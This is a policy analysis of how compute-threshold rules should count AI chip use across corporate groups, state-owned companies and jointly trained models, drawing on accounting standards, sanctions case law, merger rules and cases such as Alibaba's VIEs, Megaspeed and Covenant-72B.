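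Compute customers also have less incentive to reduce their stakes. Deripaska's company stood to lose access to the dollar, while a company that enters a due diligence tier has to fill in some forms. Few businesses would give up the majority of a subsidiary to avoid that. Customers who want to conceal a large project might, but lowering the threshold from 50 to 25 percent would do little to stop them, because they could hold 24 percent instead of 49, or have a friend set up a company in which they owned nothing. Adding a test of who actually controls the company would be more useful.

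A counting rule can at least stop a company from removing past use from its total by selling a subsidiary at the last minute. The provider or hub should assign each day's compute to whoever owned the subsidiary that day. If P sold its subsidiary A on day 300 of the twelve-month window, A's use during those 300 days would stay in P's total until it dropped out of the window, and only A's later use would count toward the buyer's total. P could still lower its future count by selling A, but it would then no longer own the company that does the work.

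## Control without majority ownership

In the running example, P controls V by contract but owns none of its shares, so a count based on ownership leaves V's 5 units out of P's total. Many Chinese technology groups contain companies like V. China restricts or bars foreign ownership in several industries, including parts of telecommunications and online media, so companies in those industries have used contracts like P's to raise money abroad.

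### Inside a variable interest entity

In a typical structure, foreign investors buy shares in a listed company, often incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China. A separate operating company, the VIE, holds the licences that foreigners can't hold. Its shares belong to a few Chinese citizens, the nominal shareholders, who have signed contracts with the subsidiary.

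Alibaba describes its own contracts in the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Contract | Effect |
|---|---|
| Loan | The subsidiary lends the nominal shareholders the money they invest in the VIE, free of interest |
| Proxy | A person chosen by the subsidiary casts the shareholders' votes, including votes for directors |
| Call option | The subsidiary can buy the shares at a low set price when Chinese law allows it |
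| Share pledge | The subsidiary has a claim on the shares if the shareholders break the agreements |
| Exclusive services | The VIE pays the subsidiary fees that take up nearly all its profit |

The proxy gives Alibaba the nominal shareholders' voting rights, and the service fees transfer the profits to Alibaba, so the shareholders keep little more than registered ownership.

Alibaba owns most of its business directly and uses VIEs mainly to hold licences. However, its filings have listed Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., a cloud company in mainland China, as a VIE, so the VIE structure matters for compute.

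For many of its VIEs, Alibaba has put several layers between the operating company and the individuals who ultimately own it. A Chinese holding company owns the VIE, and two partnerships each own half of the holding company. The partners are Alibaba managers and a company that such managers own. An ownership test that starts at the VIE goes up through the holding company and the partnerships to the managers. A test that starts at the listed company goes down to the Chinese subsidiary and stops, because the subsidiary owns none of the VIE. If the same partnerships own several VIEs, the test may combine those VIEs into a separate customer group with no link to Alibaba.

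The same test works well for Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) traces Apex through a Cayman holding company to the listed parent. An ownership count would include Apex, a small office in Singapore, but could leave out a cloud company in China.

### Five tests of control

Accountants dealt with control without majority ownership long ago, because a company could otherwise hide debts in a business it ran but didn't own. Sanctions and AI law have since added their own tests.

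| Test | Main wording, shortened | Evidence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 10, the international accounting standard | Power over a company, exposure to its variable returns, and the ability to use the power to affect them | Votes, contracts, how widely other owners are spread | The parent's accountants, then its auditor |
| US primary-beneficiary test | Power over the activities that matter most to the VIE's economic performance, plus potentially significant losses or benefits | Contracts, financing, guarantees | The same |
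| EU sanctions guidance | Ownership of half or more, or any of several signs of control | Board appointments, voting agreements, rights over assets | Each business, then national authorities and courts |
| UK sanctions regulations | More than half of the shares or votes, power over most board seats, or a reasonable expectation that the company would follow a person's wishes | Anything relevant, including informal influence | The same |
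| California's SB 53 | "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" | Not specified | The developer, then the state's Attorney General and the courts |

All five can cover Alibaba's VIEs. They differ more on minority stakes. In one of IFRS 10's worked examples, an investor with 48 percent of the votes has control because thousands of small shareholders hold the rest. In another, an investor with 45 percent lacks control because two other investors hold 26 percent each and together could outvote it.

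US accountants also use the term VIE more broadly. It can mean, for example, a company with too little money from shareholders to operate without further support, such as a firm set up to own one building. The primary beneficiary is whoever has both the power over the VIE and the financial stake in it. That party includes the VIE in its consolidated accounts, which present a group as if it were one company.

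The EU's list is easy to apply but can be too broad for compute. One of its signs of control is a right to use all or part of a company's assets. Read literally, this sign covers every customer that rents a chip from a provider. The guidance lets a business show that there is no control despite one of the signs, but someone has to make that case each time.

The UK wording sets a general test instead of a list. A person has control if they could, "in most cases or in significant respects", get the company's affairs conducted as they wish, by whatever means. That can cover a founder who sold every share but still gives the orders. Applying the test means predicting what would happen if the person gave an order, and English judges have disagreed about how to apply it to states.

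Under SB 53, a frontier developer becomes a "large" one, with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned $50 million would qualify if its parent earned $2 billion. But the law's affiliate definition depends on "control", which it doesn't define, so a laboratory whose largest investor holds 35 percent and several vetoes can't be sure whether to count that investor's revenue. If it wrongly leaves the revenue out and fails to meet a large developer's duties, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

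### Microsoft, OpenAI and other hard cases

Microsoft is a large minority investor in OpenAI and rents it chips. Share sales to other investors have reduced Microsoft's stake since October 2025. Under terms the two companies revised in April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI can serve its products from any cloud.

Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a company it can influence but doesn't control, so it doesn't consolidate OpenAI. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its commercial policy, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for compute. The OpenAI Foundation does have control under most of these tests, because it appoints the board.

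A compute count should keep Microsoft and OpenAI separate. OpenAI decides what software runs on the chips it rents, so the use is OpenAI's. Combining them would not change their tiers, since both are far above any threshold, but the same rule would affect small companies. If a cloud company took 30 percent of a start-up in exchange for free computing, the start-up would enter the top tier because of its investor's use, even if it trained only small models.

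Many minority investors have vetoes. A veto over selling the company or issuing new shares protects an investor's money, and IFRS 10 doesn't treat such protective rights as power over the company. Under EU merger law, which is stricter, an investor may have joint control if it can block the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. An investor with a veto over compute contracts can stop a training run but can't order one. A counting rule should therefore not combine the investor's compute use with the company's because of a veto alone.

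Control is harder to identify when a nominee holds shares for somebody else, often under a private agreement, because the register names the nominee instead of the real owner. A provider can ask who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends and who instructs the directors. It can also require the customer to declare that nobody holds shares on another's behalf, which at least gives the provider grounds to end the contract if the declaration is false.

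A company can also sell most of its capacity to one customer. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a venture to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent and will lease the whole site, but it decided that it wasn't the venture's primary beneficiary and left the venture out of its consolidated accounts. The compute would still count as Meta's because Meta will run the chips. Whether a large customer controls its provider matters only if the rule would also count the capacity that the provider sells to others toward that customer's total.

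### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips within about two years. Its ownership matters because, since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Renting out the same chips abroad didn't require a licence until November 2026. A Chinese parent would therefore have changed which chip sales to Megaspeed were legal, but a Chinese customer would not have. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the US inquiry covers the company's ownership structure and possible smuggling.

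On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to the Entity List. The bureau cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had happened. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026) notes that the rule lists the same three addresses for two of the Malaysian companies but doesn't describe how the seven companies are related.

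Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. According to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), the government identified Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, as one of the company's key controllers. It suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reported on 25 November that no authority had found Megaspeed in breach of the export rules.

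Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) reports that Swiftdata has held all of Megaspeed's shares since November 2023, according to Singapore's company register, and that the two companies have the same sole director. Huang controlled Megaspeed before Swiftdata acquired the shares. Unless she also owned Swiftdata, an ownership check in early 2025 would have missed her, even though the government considered her a key controller.

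*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes internal records, examined by Reuters, of about $13.3 billion in contracts and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, some of them overlapping. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits by Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, together more than twelve times Megaspeed's 2024 revenue. Another entry adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity for Apex (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second).

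That figure equals 249 racks at 180 petaflops each, which is the 16-bit speed of one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had ordered 249 Blackwell "computing modules" in July 2025, which suggests that Speedmatrix bought them for Apex. If so, the capacity was about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who used all the equipment, so the records don't prove that most of Megaspeed's capacity went to one customer.

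Speedmatrix also pledged assets to Apex as security. AsiaOne cites a Financial Times report that the pledge covered the whole business, but the corporate records Liang describes refer to specified equipment, intellectual property and related rights.

Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said that reviews by the bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

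A counting rule could handle much of this without deciding who controlled Megaspeed. Any capacity Apex used would count towards Apex and, through ordinary share ownership, towards Alibaba. Adding Megaspeed's other business to Alibaba's total would require evidence that Alibaba could direct Megaspeed. Large deposits and a pledge are not enough. A lender usually gains power over pledged assets only if the borrower defaults, and a person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry.

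As with Inspur, the listing leaves out part of the group. An Australian subsidiary of Megaspeed is not among the seven. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, Megaspeed's ownership alone doesn't bring the subsidiary under the restrictions.

### When providers have to judge control

The case for control tests is that ownership is easy to rearrange. A parent that cuts its stake from 60 to 49 percent gives up some profit and votes, but one that uses variable interest entity (VIE) contracts can hold no shares and give up almost nothing. A rule based only on ownership would therefore give customers an easy way to keep a subsidiary out of the count.

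A compute provider has little time to judge control, though. The UK authority took about fifteen months to decide the Microsoft and OpenAI case, even with legal powers to demand documents. The earlier 60-day run would have ended long before then. Two providers could also disagree about the same company and so calculate different compute totals for the customer. As with workload exemptions, the provider also has a financial interest in the answer.

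Contracts can also be a misleading guide to control. In June 2020 the board of Arm's Chinese joint venture voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he stayed in charge until 2022, largely because he had the company seal, which works as a binding signature in China. For almost two years, the board's powers were a poor guide to who controlled the company. Alibaba similarly warns investors that its VIE contracts may be less effective than ownership at giving it control.

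One compromise is to use ownership to determine whose compute is counted together, and to treat signs of control only as a reason to ask questions. The Affiliates Rule took this approach, which let exporters concentrate on the doubtful cases. Kharon notes that the rule's warning signs included shared leadership and significant minority stakes.

The unmodified compromise fails for V because Provider Z would ask about V's contracts, learn that P controlled V, and still leave V's 5 units out of P's total. The provider has to be able to change the count based on the answers it gets.

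A better version would treat three things the same as owning half the shares: a contract that lets another company cast half or more of the votes, a right to appoint half or more of the directors, and consolidated accounts that include the customer. A provider can check documents for these without judging anyone's influence. For consolidated accounts, the parent's accountants and auditor have already made that judgment. P's group would then have 16 units instead of 11, and Z would have to check V, even though V's own use is well below the threshold.

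The provider would only ask questions if it saw weaker signs of control, such as a shared director, a common address, a pledge over most of a company's assets or a single dominant customer. If the answers left real doubt, the provider would pass the case to the regulator, whose decision would apply at every provider. The customer could keep working in the meantime if it went through the higher tier's checks.

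| Link | Half the shares | Consolidated accounts | UK wording | Shares or one of the three documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and its VIEs | No | Yes | Yes | Counted together |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI | No | Probably | Yes | Counted together |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No | No | Probably not | Separate, with questions |
| Lender with a pledge, before any default | No | Usually not | Depends on the facts | Separate, with questions |
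| Secret owner behind a nominee | Not on the register | Only if disclosed | Yes, with proof | Separate until questions reveal the owner |

Customers can avoid having the three documents, but doing so is harder than staying under a share threshold. A parent that gave up its proxy and its right to appoint directors would have to trust the nominal shareholders with its business. A listed company that stopped consolidating a VIE would have to remove the VIE's revenue from its accounts, and few would do this to avoid an identity check.

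A private owner who relies on a friend's word would leave no such documents. The provider may still notice that one bank account pays for both companies, that the same engineers log in to both companies' accounts, or that one company's checkpoints keep moving to the other's storage. The provider can see the payments and logins in its own records without reading customer data. They are better reasons to ask questions than a shared address, which may only mean that both companies hired the same company secretary.

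## Companies owned by the same government

A government can own half or more of many companies that have little to do with each other. If a counting rule treats the government as their ultimate parent, they all count as one customer. A state oil company, telecom operator, railway and post office would then share one compute total.

China's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the central government's shares in about 100 large companies, including the oil producer China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) and the phone company China Mobile. If each of the 100 ran a single server with eight AI chips all year, together they would use 7.0 million chip-hours. That is just over the earlier threshold of 6.9 million (10^25 FLOP), so all 100 would enter the tier, even though each would spend only about $140,000 a year on compute.

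Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), is more directly involved in AI. It set up the AI company Humain in 2025 and owns most of it, along with about 62 percent of the telecom operator stc. The Saudi state directly owns more than 80 percent of the oil company Aramco. Counting PIF's companies together would combine Humain's compute with stc's, and counting all the state's companies together would add Aramco's.

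Ignoring state ownership has the opposite problem. If ten SASAC companies each used 6 million chip-hours on parts of one government project, the project would use 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP and none of the ten would enter the tier.

### Independent decisions in EU merger control

The European Commission reviews a merger only if the companies involved are large enough, and it normally counts a company's whole group. It counts two state companies separately if they make their decisions independently of each other and of the state. The European Commission's *EDF / CGN / NNB Group of Companies* (2016) gives two criteria for this:

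1. whether the company decides its own strategy, business plan and budget
2. whether the state can coordinate its companies' commercial conduct, either by ordering it or by making it easier

For the second, the Commission has looked at whether the companies share directors and whether they have safeguards against exchanging confidential information.

In that case, the French electricity company EDF and the Chinese nuclear company CGN planned to take joint control of companies that would build three nuclear power plants in Britain. SASAC owned 90 percent of CGN. The Commission had jurisdiction only if CGN and any state companies counted with it had EU sales above €250 million, and CGN alone did not. Global Law Office (2020) explains that the Commission had been able to leave open in earlier cases whether to count Chinese state companies together, but this time it needed an answer to know whether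 it could review the deal.

CGN argued that Chinese law required the government not to intervene in state companies' business. It also said it shared no directors with SASAC and that its confidentiality policy prevented it from exchanging information with other state companies. The Commission replied that SASAC could appoint and remove senior managers, assessed their performance and received the companies' annual investment plans. Separate boards had not prevented the government from directing CGN and its main Chinese competitor to join an export alliance in 2014.

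The Commission therefore added up the sales of all SASAC's companies in the energy industry. One of them, the chemical group ChemChina, owned oil refineries and had enough EU sales to take the total past €250 million. The Commission left open whether to include companies owned by China's provincial governments.

Limiting the group to one industry made sense for nuclear power, where the Commission had evidence of coordination. It would exclude few companies from a count of compute, because oil companies, banks and phone companies all rent the same chips. The second criterion is also too broad, because it covers companies the state *can* coordinate, even if it doesn't. In February 2024 SASAC told its companies to speed up their work on AI and build computing centers. On the Commission's reasoning, that instruction might be enough to combine the compute of all 100 companies, even if CNPC used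 its chips to interpret seismic surveys and China Mobile used its own to answer customers.

Companies also have to apply the EU test themselves before they notify a merger, and Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* warns of significant fines for those that get it wrong. A compute customer would find such a test even harder to apply, because it may not know what the government has told other state companies to do. A regulator should apply it instead.

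### US merger filings and the missing parent

The US merger-filing rules, which offered a good model for joint ventures, avoid the problem by allowing only an "entity" to be an ultimate parent and excluding foreign governments and their agencies from that term. vLex's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Regulations* shows one exception for a foreign government's "corporation or unincorporated entity engaged in commerce", which does count as an entity. The search for a parent therefore stops at the highest business below the government.

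An informal interpretation published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this to a city-owned company and concludes that the company was its own ultimate parent. A corporation can't use the same definition to avoid the rules altogether. In 2022, one asked FTC staff to confirm that it was part of a foreign government and therefore not an entity, but the staff disagreed (FTC, 2022).

Under this definition, CNPC and China Mobile would probably be separate customers, because SASAC is a government agency. Humain and stc might be one customer, because PIF invests commercially and could count as an entity. But whether a state holds its shares through a commission or a fund does not indicate which companies can use each other's chips. A government could also split a group in two by moving one company's shares from the fund to a ministry.

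Another provision exempts a deal from filing if a foreign state controls the buyer's or seller's ultimate parent and the assets are in that state, according to CustomsMobile's *Acquisitions by or from foreign governmental entities*. A compute rule should not copy this exemption, because it would leave out most of the chips that a company like China Mobile uses.

### Connected borrowers under the Basel rules

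Bank regulators limit how much a bank can lend to borrowers that are likely to fail together. Under the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, part of the international standards for banks, two borrowers are connected if one controls the other or if one's financial problems would probably make it hard for the other to repay. Holding more than half of the votes in a company automatically counts as control. One sign of dependence is that a company gets half or more of its income from the other.

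The Basel Committee's *Exposure measurement* does not require a bank to group two companies controlled by the same state if they are "otherwise not connected". A bank can therefore treat the oil company Equinor and the telecom operator Telenor as separate borrowers, even though the Norwegian state owns 67 percent of Equinor and about 54 percent of Telenor. If Telenor came to depend on Equinor for half its income, the bank would normally have to group them, whoever owned their shares.

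This is a better model for compute than either set of merger rules. Two companies aren't connected just because the same state owns them, but they still count as connected if something else links them. Only the test for a connection has to change, because a compute tier should group companies that work together, and two companies can depend on each other financially without sharing chips.

Under the Basel rules, a bank has to look for economic dependence only when its exposure to one borrower exceeds 5 percent of its core capital, half the level at which an exposure counts as large. A compute regulator could similarly keep the search manageable by ignoring state companies that use very little compute.

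### Does the president control every company?

The UK sanctions test is whether a person could, if they chose to, get a company run as they wish. It has no exception for states. The UK has sanctioned President Vladimir Putin, who could probably get a great many Russian companies run as he wishes.

The English courts considered this when two Russian banks sued the businessman Boris Mints and his sons for about $850 million. The UK had sanctioned one of the banks but not the other, National Bank Trust, which belonged almost entirely to Russia's central bank. The Mints family argued that the sanctions also applied to National Bank Trust because Putin and the central bank's governor, who were both under sanctions, controlled it. The High Court judge decided that the test didn't cover control through political office.

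The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (2023). The regulation covers control "by whatever means", and the court found nothing in it that excluded political office. It accepted that Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia" and said that if this result was absurd, the government and Parliament should change the wording. These remarks didn't bind later courts, because the banks had already won on other grounds.

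The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) quickly responded that it did not presume that sanctioned officials controlled private companies in their countries. Government guidance from November 2023, quoted in Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control*, added that Putin did not control every entity in the Russian economy "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". Anyone who thought he controlled a particular private company would need evidence.

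The same month, the High Court heard a claim by Litasco, the trading arm of the private Russian oil company Lukoil, for a debt of about €44 million. The buyer, a West African fuel trader, argued that sanctions prevented it from paying. The judge accepted that Putin might have the means to take control of Litasco, but JD Supra's *Losing control* explains that there was no evidence he was using them. The judge also distinguished Litasco and Lukoil from National Bank Trust, which belonged to a public body. Debevoise's *Third Time Lucky?* (2023) concludes that a hypothetical right to control a company is unlikely to be enough.

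In *Hellard*, a 2024 bankruptcy case, the High Court told trustees to treat several Russian banks as free of sanctions unless new evidence appeared. Hill Dickinson's *Further clarification on meaning of ownership or control by a designated person* (2024) summarises the test as "current and demonstrable" control. Watson Farley & Williams' *Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) finds that the courts have moved away from the broad reading of control in *Mints*.

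The Court of Appeal's reading was closer to the words "if P chose to", where P is the sanctioned person. That is a good reason not to use those words in a counting rule, because a powerful government could direct almost any company in its territory if it chose to, including private ones. The rule should instead depend on what the government has actually directed.

A provider can't gather that kind of evidence in the middle of a training run, but it may not need to. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled on a shipowner's refusal to load oil from a Russian company, whose sanctioned owner had reportedly transferred it to his brother. The contract required only a reasonable judgment that there was a real risk of sanctions, so the shipowner didn't have to prove who controlled the company (Squire Patton Boggs, *The "real risk" threshold for sanctions exposure*, 2026). *Sanctions clause interpreted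 by the Court of Appeal* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the case is going to the Supreme Court. A compute rule could likewise let a provider refer two state companies to the regulator on reasonable suspicion, but require the regulator to have evidence before counting their compute together.

### Four ways to count state companies

A rule can combine all the companies a state owns, or it can ignore state ownership. It can also combine the companies under each ministry or holding company, or combine companies only where there is evidence of joint direction or pooled compute.

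| Rule | Equinor and Telenor | CNPC and China Mobile | Humain and stc | Two public universities in one US state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the state owns | Together | Together | Together | Together |
| Nothing through the state | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| By ministry or holding company | Together | Together | Together | Depends on their governing boards |
| On evidence | Separate | Separate, unless they share a project or chips | Depends on who uses the shared data centers | Separate, unless they share a project or chips |

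Grouping companies by ministry can be arbitrary, as the Norwegian example shows. The same ministry now manages the state's shares in Equinor and Telenor, but a different ministry managed the Equinor shares until the early 2020s. Under this rule, a government reorganisation would have turned the two companies into one customer without changing how much compute either used.

The evidence test gives the most sensible results if it requires specific evidence. An order or budget that gives several companies parts of one AI project would qualify, and so would a right to use each other's chips. A general instruction to adopt AI, like SASAC's, would not. The test is harder to apply to Humain and stc, which announced plans in December 2025 for a joint venture to build data centers. If the venture rents its chips to outside customers, the use counts toward those customers' totals. If Humain and stc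 use the chips to train a shared model, the regulator should count the two companies' compute together.

Public universities need their own rule. A letter to the FTC (2000) records the staff's view that a US state agency is never an "entity", even if it is a corporation. If a compute rule copied that definition, it could exclude public universities from the count while including private ones. Each university should instead count as a customer with no parent. Some would still be very large. The University of California's ten campuses belong to one corporation, so if each used 700,000 chip-hours, the university would enter the tier. It could then provide its identity documents once for all ten.

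National supercomputing centers are mostly compute providers. Researchers apply for time and decide what software to run, so the use belongs to their institutions. When a government assigns the machines to its own project, the use belongs to the agency running the project. For example, the US executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 directed the Department of Energy to bring its laboratories' supercomputers together on one platform and train scientific AI models. Compute for those models should count as the department's. China's national supercomputing internet, launched in 2024, also links centers, but it rents time to outside customers, and their use of the same marketplace isn't evidence that they are working together.

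The evidence test is weak because a government can keep its orders secret. The hub described earlier could partly make up for this by keeping a separate total for each government's companies. These totals would not put any company in the tier, but the regulator could use them to decide when to ask questions. The ten SASAC companies with 6 million chip-hours each would stand out immediately, but the hundred companies with one server each would not appear, because each uses only about a tenth of the reporting floor.

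### Whether to treat all states alike

The case for treating some states more strictly is that their governments have more power over companies and reveal less about how they use it. China's intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and an outside regulator is unlikely to see an order to a Chinese state company. US merger law already treats some states differently. A provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mergers involving foreign government subsidies* requires companies that give notice of a merger to disclose subsidies from a "foreign entity of concern", a category that includes companies owned by the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

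However, a list of countries is a poor substitute for evidence about companies. Governments change such lists for reasons unrelated to compute, as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule during a trade truce shows. A hub also needs figures from other countries, which are less likely to supply them under a rule that presumes their companies act together. Friendly governments pool compute too, and the Genesis Mission is a more open example than most.

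The EDF and CGN decision shows how a neutral test can still seem one-sided. Only CGN, the Chinese company, had to answer questions about its government. The French state owned about 85 percent of EDF at the time, but EDF's own sales of €72.9 billion were far above the threshold, so the Commission did not need to look at France's other state companies.

A single test for all states is better, since a tier requires only identity checks and the November 2026 rule already restricts what Chinese companies can rent. The regulator can deal with secrecy by putting the burden of proof on companies that its state-level total has flagged. If they can't show who directs their large AI projects, the regulator would count their compute together until they do. Companies from secretive states would often find it harder to provide this proof, though not always. China Mobile's main business is listed in Hong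 Kong and publishes audited accounts, whereas Humain is unlisted and has much less on the public record.

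## Training runs shared by several organisations

Organisations with no common owner can train a model together. If three of them each supply part of the compute, each may stay under the threshold while the run as a whole exceeds it. Ownership and control tests miss this because the organisations are linked only through the run.

### Four kinds of shared run

Research groups without enough chips of their own can form a consortium and apply for time on a public supercomputer. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in a project called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. They trained it in 2022 on 384 chips of the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer. The model formula gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for BLOOM's 366 billion training tokens.

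EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, can draw on several public supercomputers, so one of its runs could involve many compute providers as well as many parties. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in the EU.

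A company can also train a model for a specific customer. In April 2024 OpenAI announced that it had built a case-law model for Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal text to one of its own models. OpenAI did not give the model's size. If it had 200 billion active parameters, the extra training would have taken only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

In other partnerships, one organisation supplies the chips and another supplies the staff. EleutherAI's volunteer researchers trained GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, on 96 chips supplied by CoreWeave. The run took about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Providers don't bill for donated chip-hours, so a counting rule has to cover them explicitly.

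Decentralised training over the internet involves the most parties. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, its first model of this kind, on up to 14 groups of eight H100s from participants it had approved. For INTELLECT-2, it collected reinforcement learning attempts from contributors' machines. But it trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The latest version appears to be INTELLECT-3.1, which cyankiwi's *INTELLECT-3.1 AWQ* repackages for smaller machines.

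A better recent example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. The project used a variant of the DiLoCo method, in which each contributor, or "peer", trained for 20 minutes at a time and then uploaded its changes, compressed more than 146 times. Software called Gauntlet scored the uploads and chose up to 20 to combine into the next shared version. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of their time training. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, but the organisers knew them only by identification numbers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and those numbers can change owners.

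| Arrangement | Case | Parties | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium on a public supercomputer | Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich, Swiss supercomputing centre | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Model made to order | Case-law model | Harvey, OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Chips from one side, staff from the other | GPT-NeoX-20B | CoreWeave, EleutherAI | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| Decentralised | Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, at least 70 peers | 4.8 × 10^23 |

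A training run on scattered chips can still belong to one company. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model split across 48 single chips in five US data centers. Several providers supplied the chips, but the company Macrocosmos seems to have rented them all. The hub described earlier would handle that case. Macrocosmos stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens, so it used only about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

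### Four ways to attribute the compute

Suppose organisations A, B and C train one model and use no other compute. A and B each supply 4 × 10^24 FLOP and C supplies 3 × 10^24. The run takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a threshold of 10^25. A chooses the design and data and decides when training stops. The table gives each count in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | A | B | C | Who enters the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
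| All compute to every party | 11 | 11 | 11 | A, B and C |
| Shares by contribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | Nobody |
| All to the party that directs the run | 11 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A number for the run | 4 | 4 | 3 | The run, at 11, with A answering for it |

Counting everything for every party leaves no gap, but it treats a university that lends one server like the organisation in charge.

Counting only the compute each organisation contributes lets the run as a whole escape the threshold, and it can also attribute compute to the wrong party. It would assign all of GPT-NeoX-20B's compute to CoreWeave and none to EleutherAI, which decided what to train. For decentralised runs, the rule would also have to specify whether rejected work counts. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers were active but only 16.9 had their work included, so nearly a third of the submissions never reached the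 model. Rejected work should count towards a peer's own use, because its chips ran, but not towards the model's total.

Attributing the run to whoever directs it follows the principle that worked for companies, which is to count compute for the party that decides what the chips do. But moving C's compute to A can hide a heavy user. Suppose C also uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its own projects. C's total is then 11 × 10^24 FLOP, but the rule would count only 8 × 10^24 and leave C outside the tier. C's contribution to the shared run should therefore count towards C's own total as well.

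When a company trains a model to order, the buyer decides what the model is for and the trainer decides how to use the chips. A rule that counted only the trainer would miss the combined compute of a buyer that ordered a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP from each of two companies. Each run should count towards both the buyer and the trainer, just as a joint venture's use counts towards both owners.

### A number for the run

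The fourth rule would work much like trade reporting in the EU, where both sides of a derivatives trade report it under the same "unique transaction identifier" so that supervisors can tell the two reports describe one trade.

For compute, the party in charge would ask the government hub for a run number before training starts, stating the planned compute and naming the other parties. Each party would give the run number to its provider, which would report chip-hours under both the customer's number and the run number. The hub would keep a total for each customer and a total for each run. Because A would have to declare the planned 11 units in advance, the checks could begin before the first job.

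Existing proposals mostly track people and companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have providers tie their usage logs to each user's identity. Those logs would show A, B and C as three separate users, each below the threshold.

Assigning run numbers requires a definition of a run, and Teutonic-I, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2026, shows why this is difficult. Each contributor trained a challenger from the current best checkpoint, and the challenger replaced that checkpoint only if it predicted text measurably better. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the competition lasted 70 days and held 2,163 contests, of which challengers won 203. Counting each attempt as a run would split the training into thousands of small runs. Giving a checkpoint and everything trained from it the same number would make the training one run, but it would also link thousands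 of strangers who adapt the same public model for their own purposes. A better definition would cover all training whose results go back into a common model, or compete to do so. Teutonic-I would then have one number, and a firm that downloaded the finished model would not share it.

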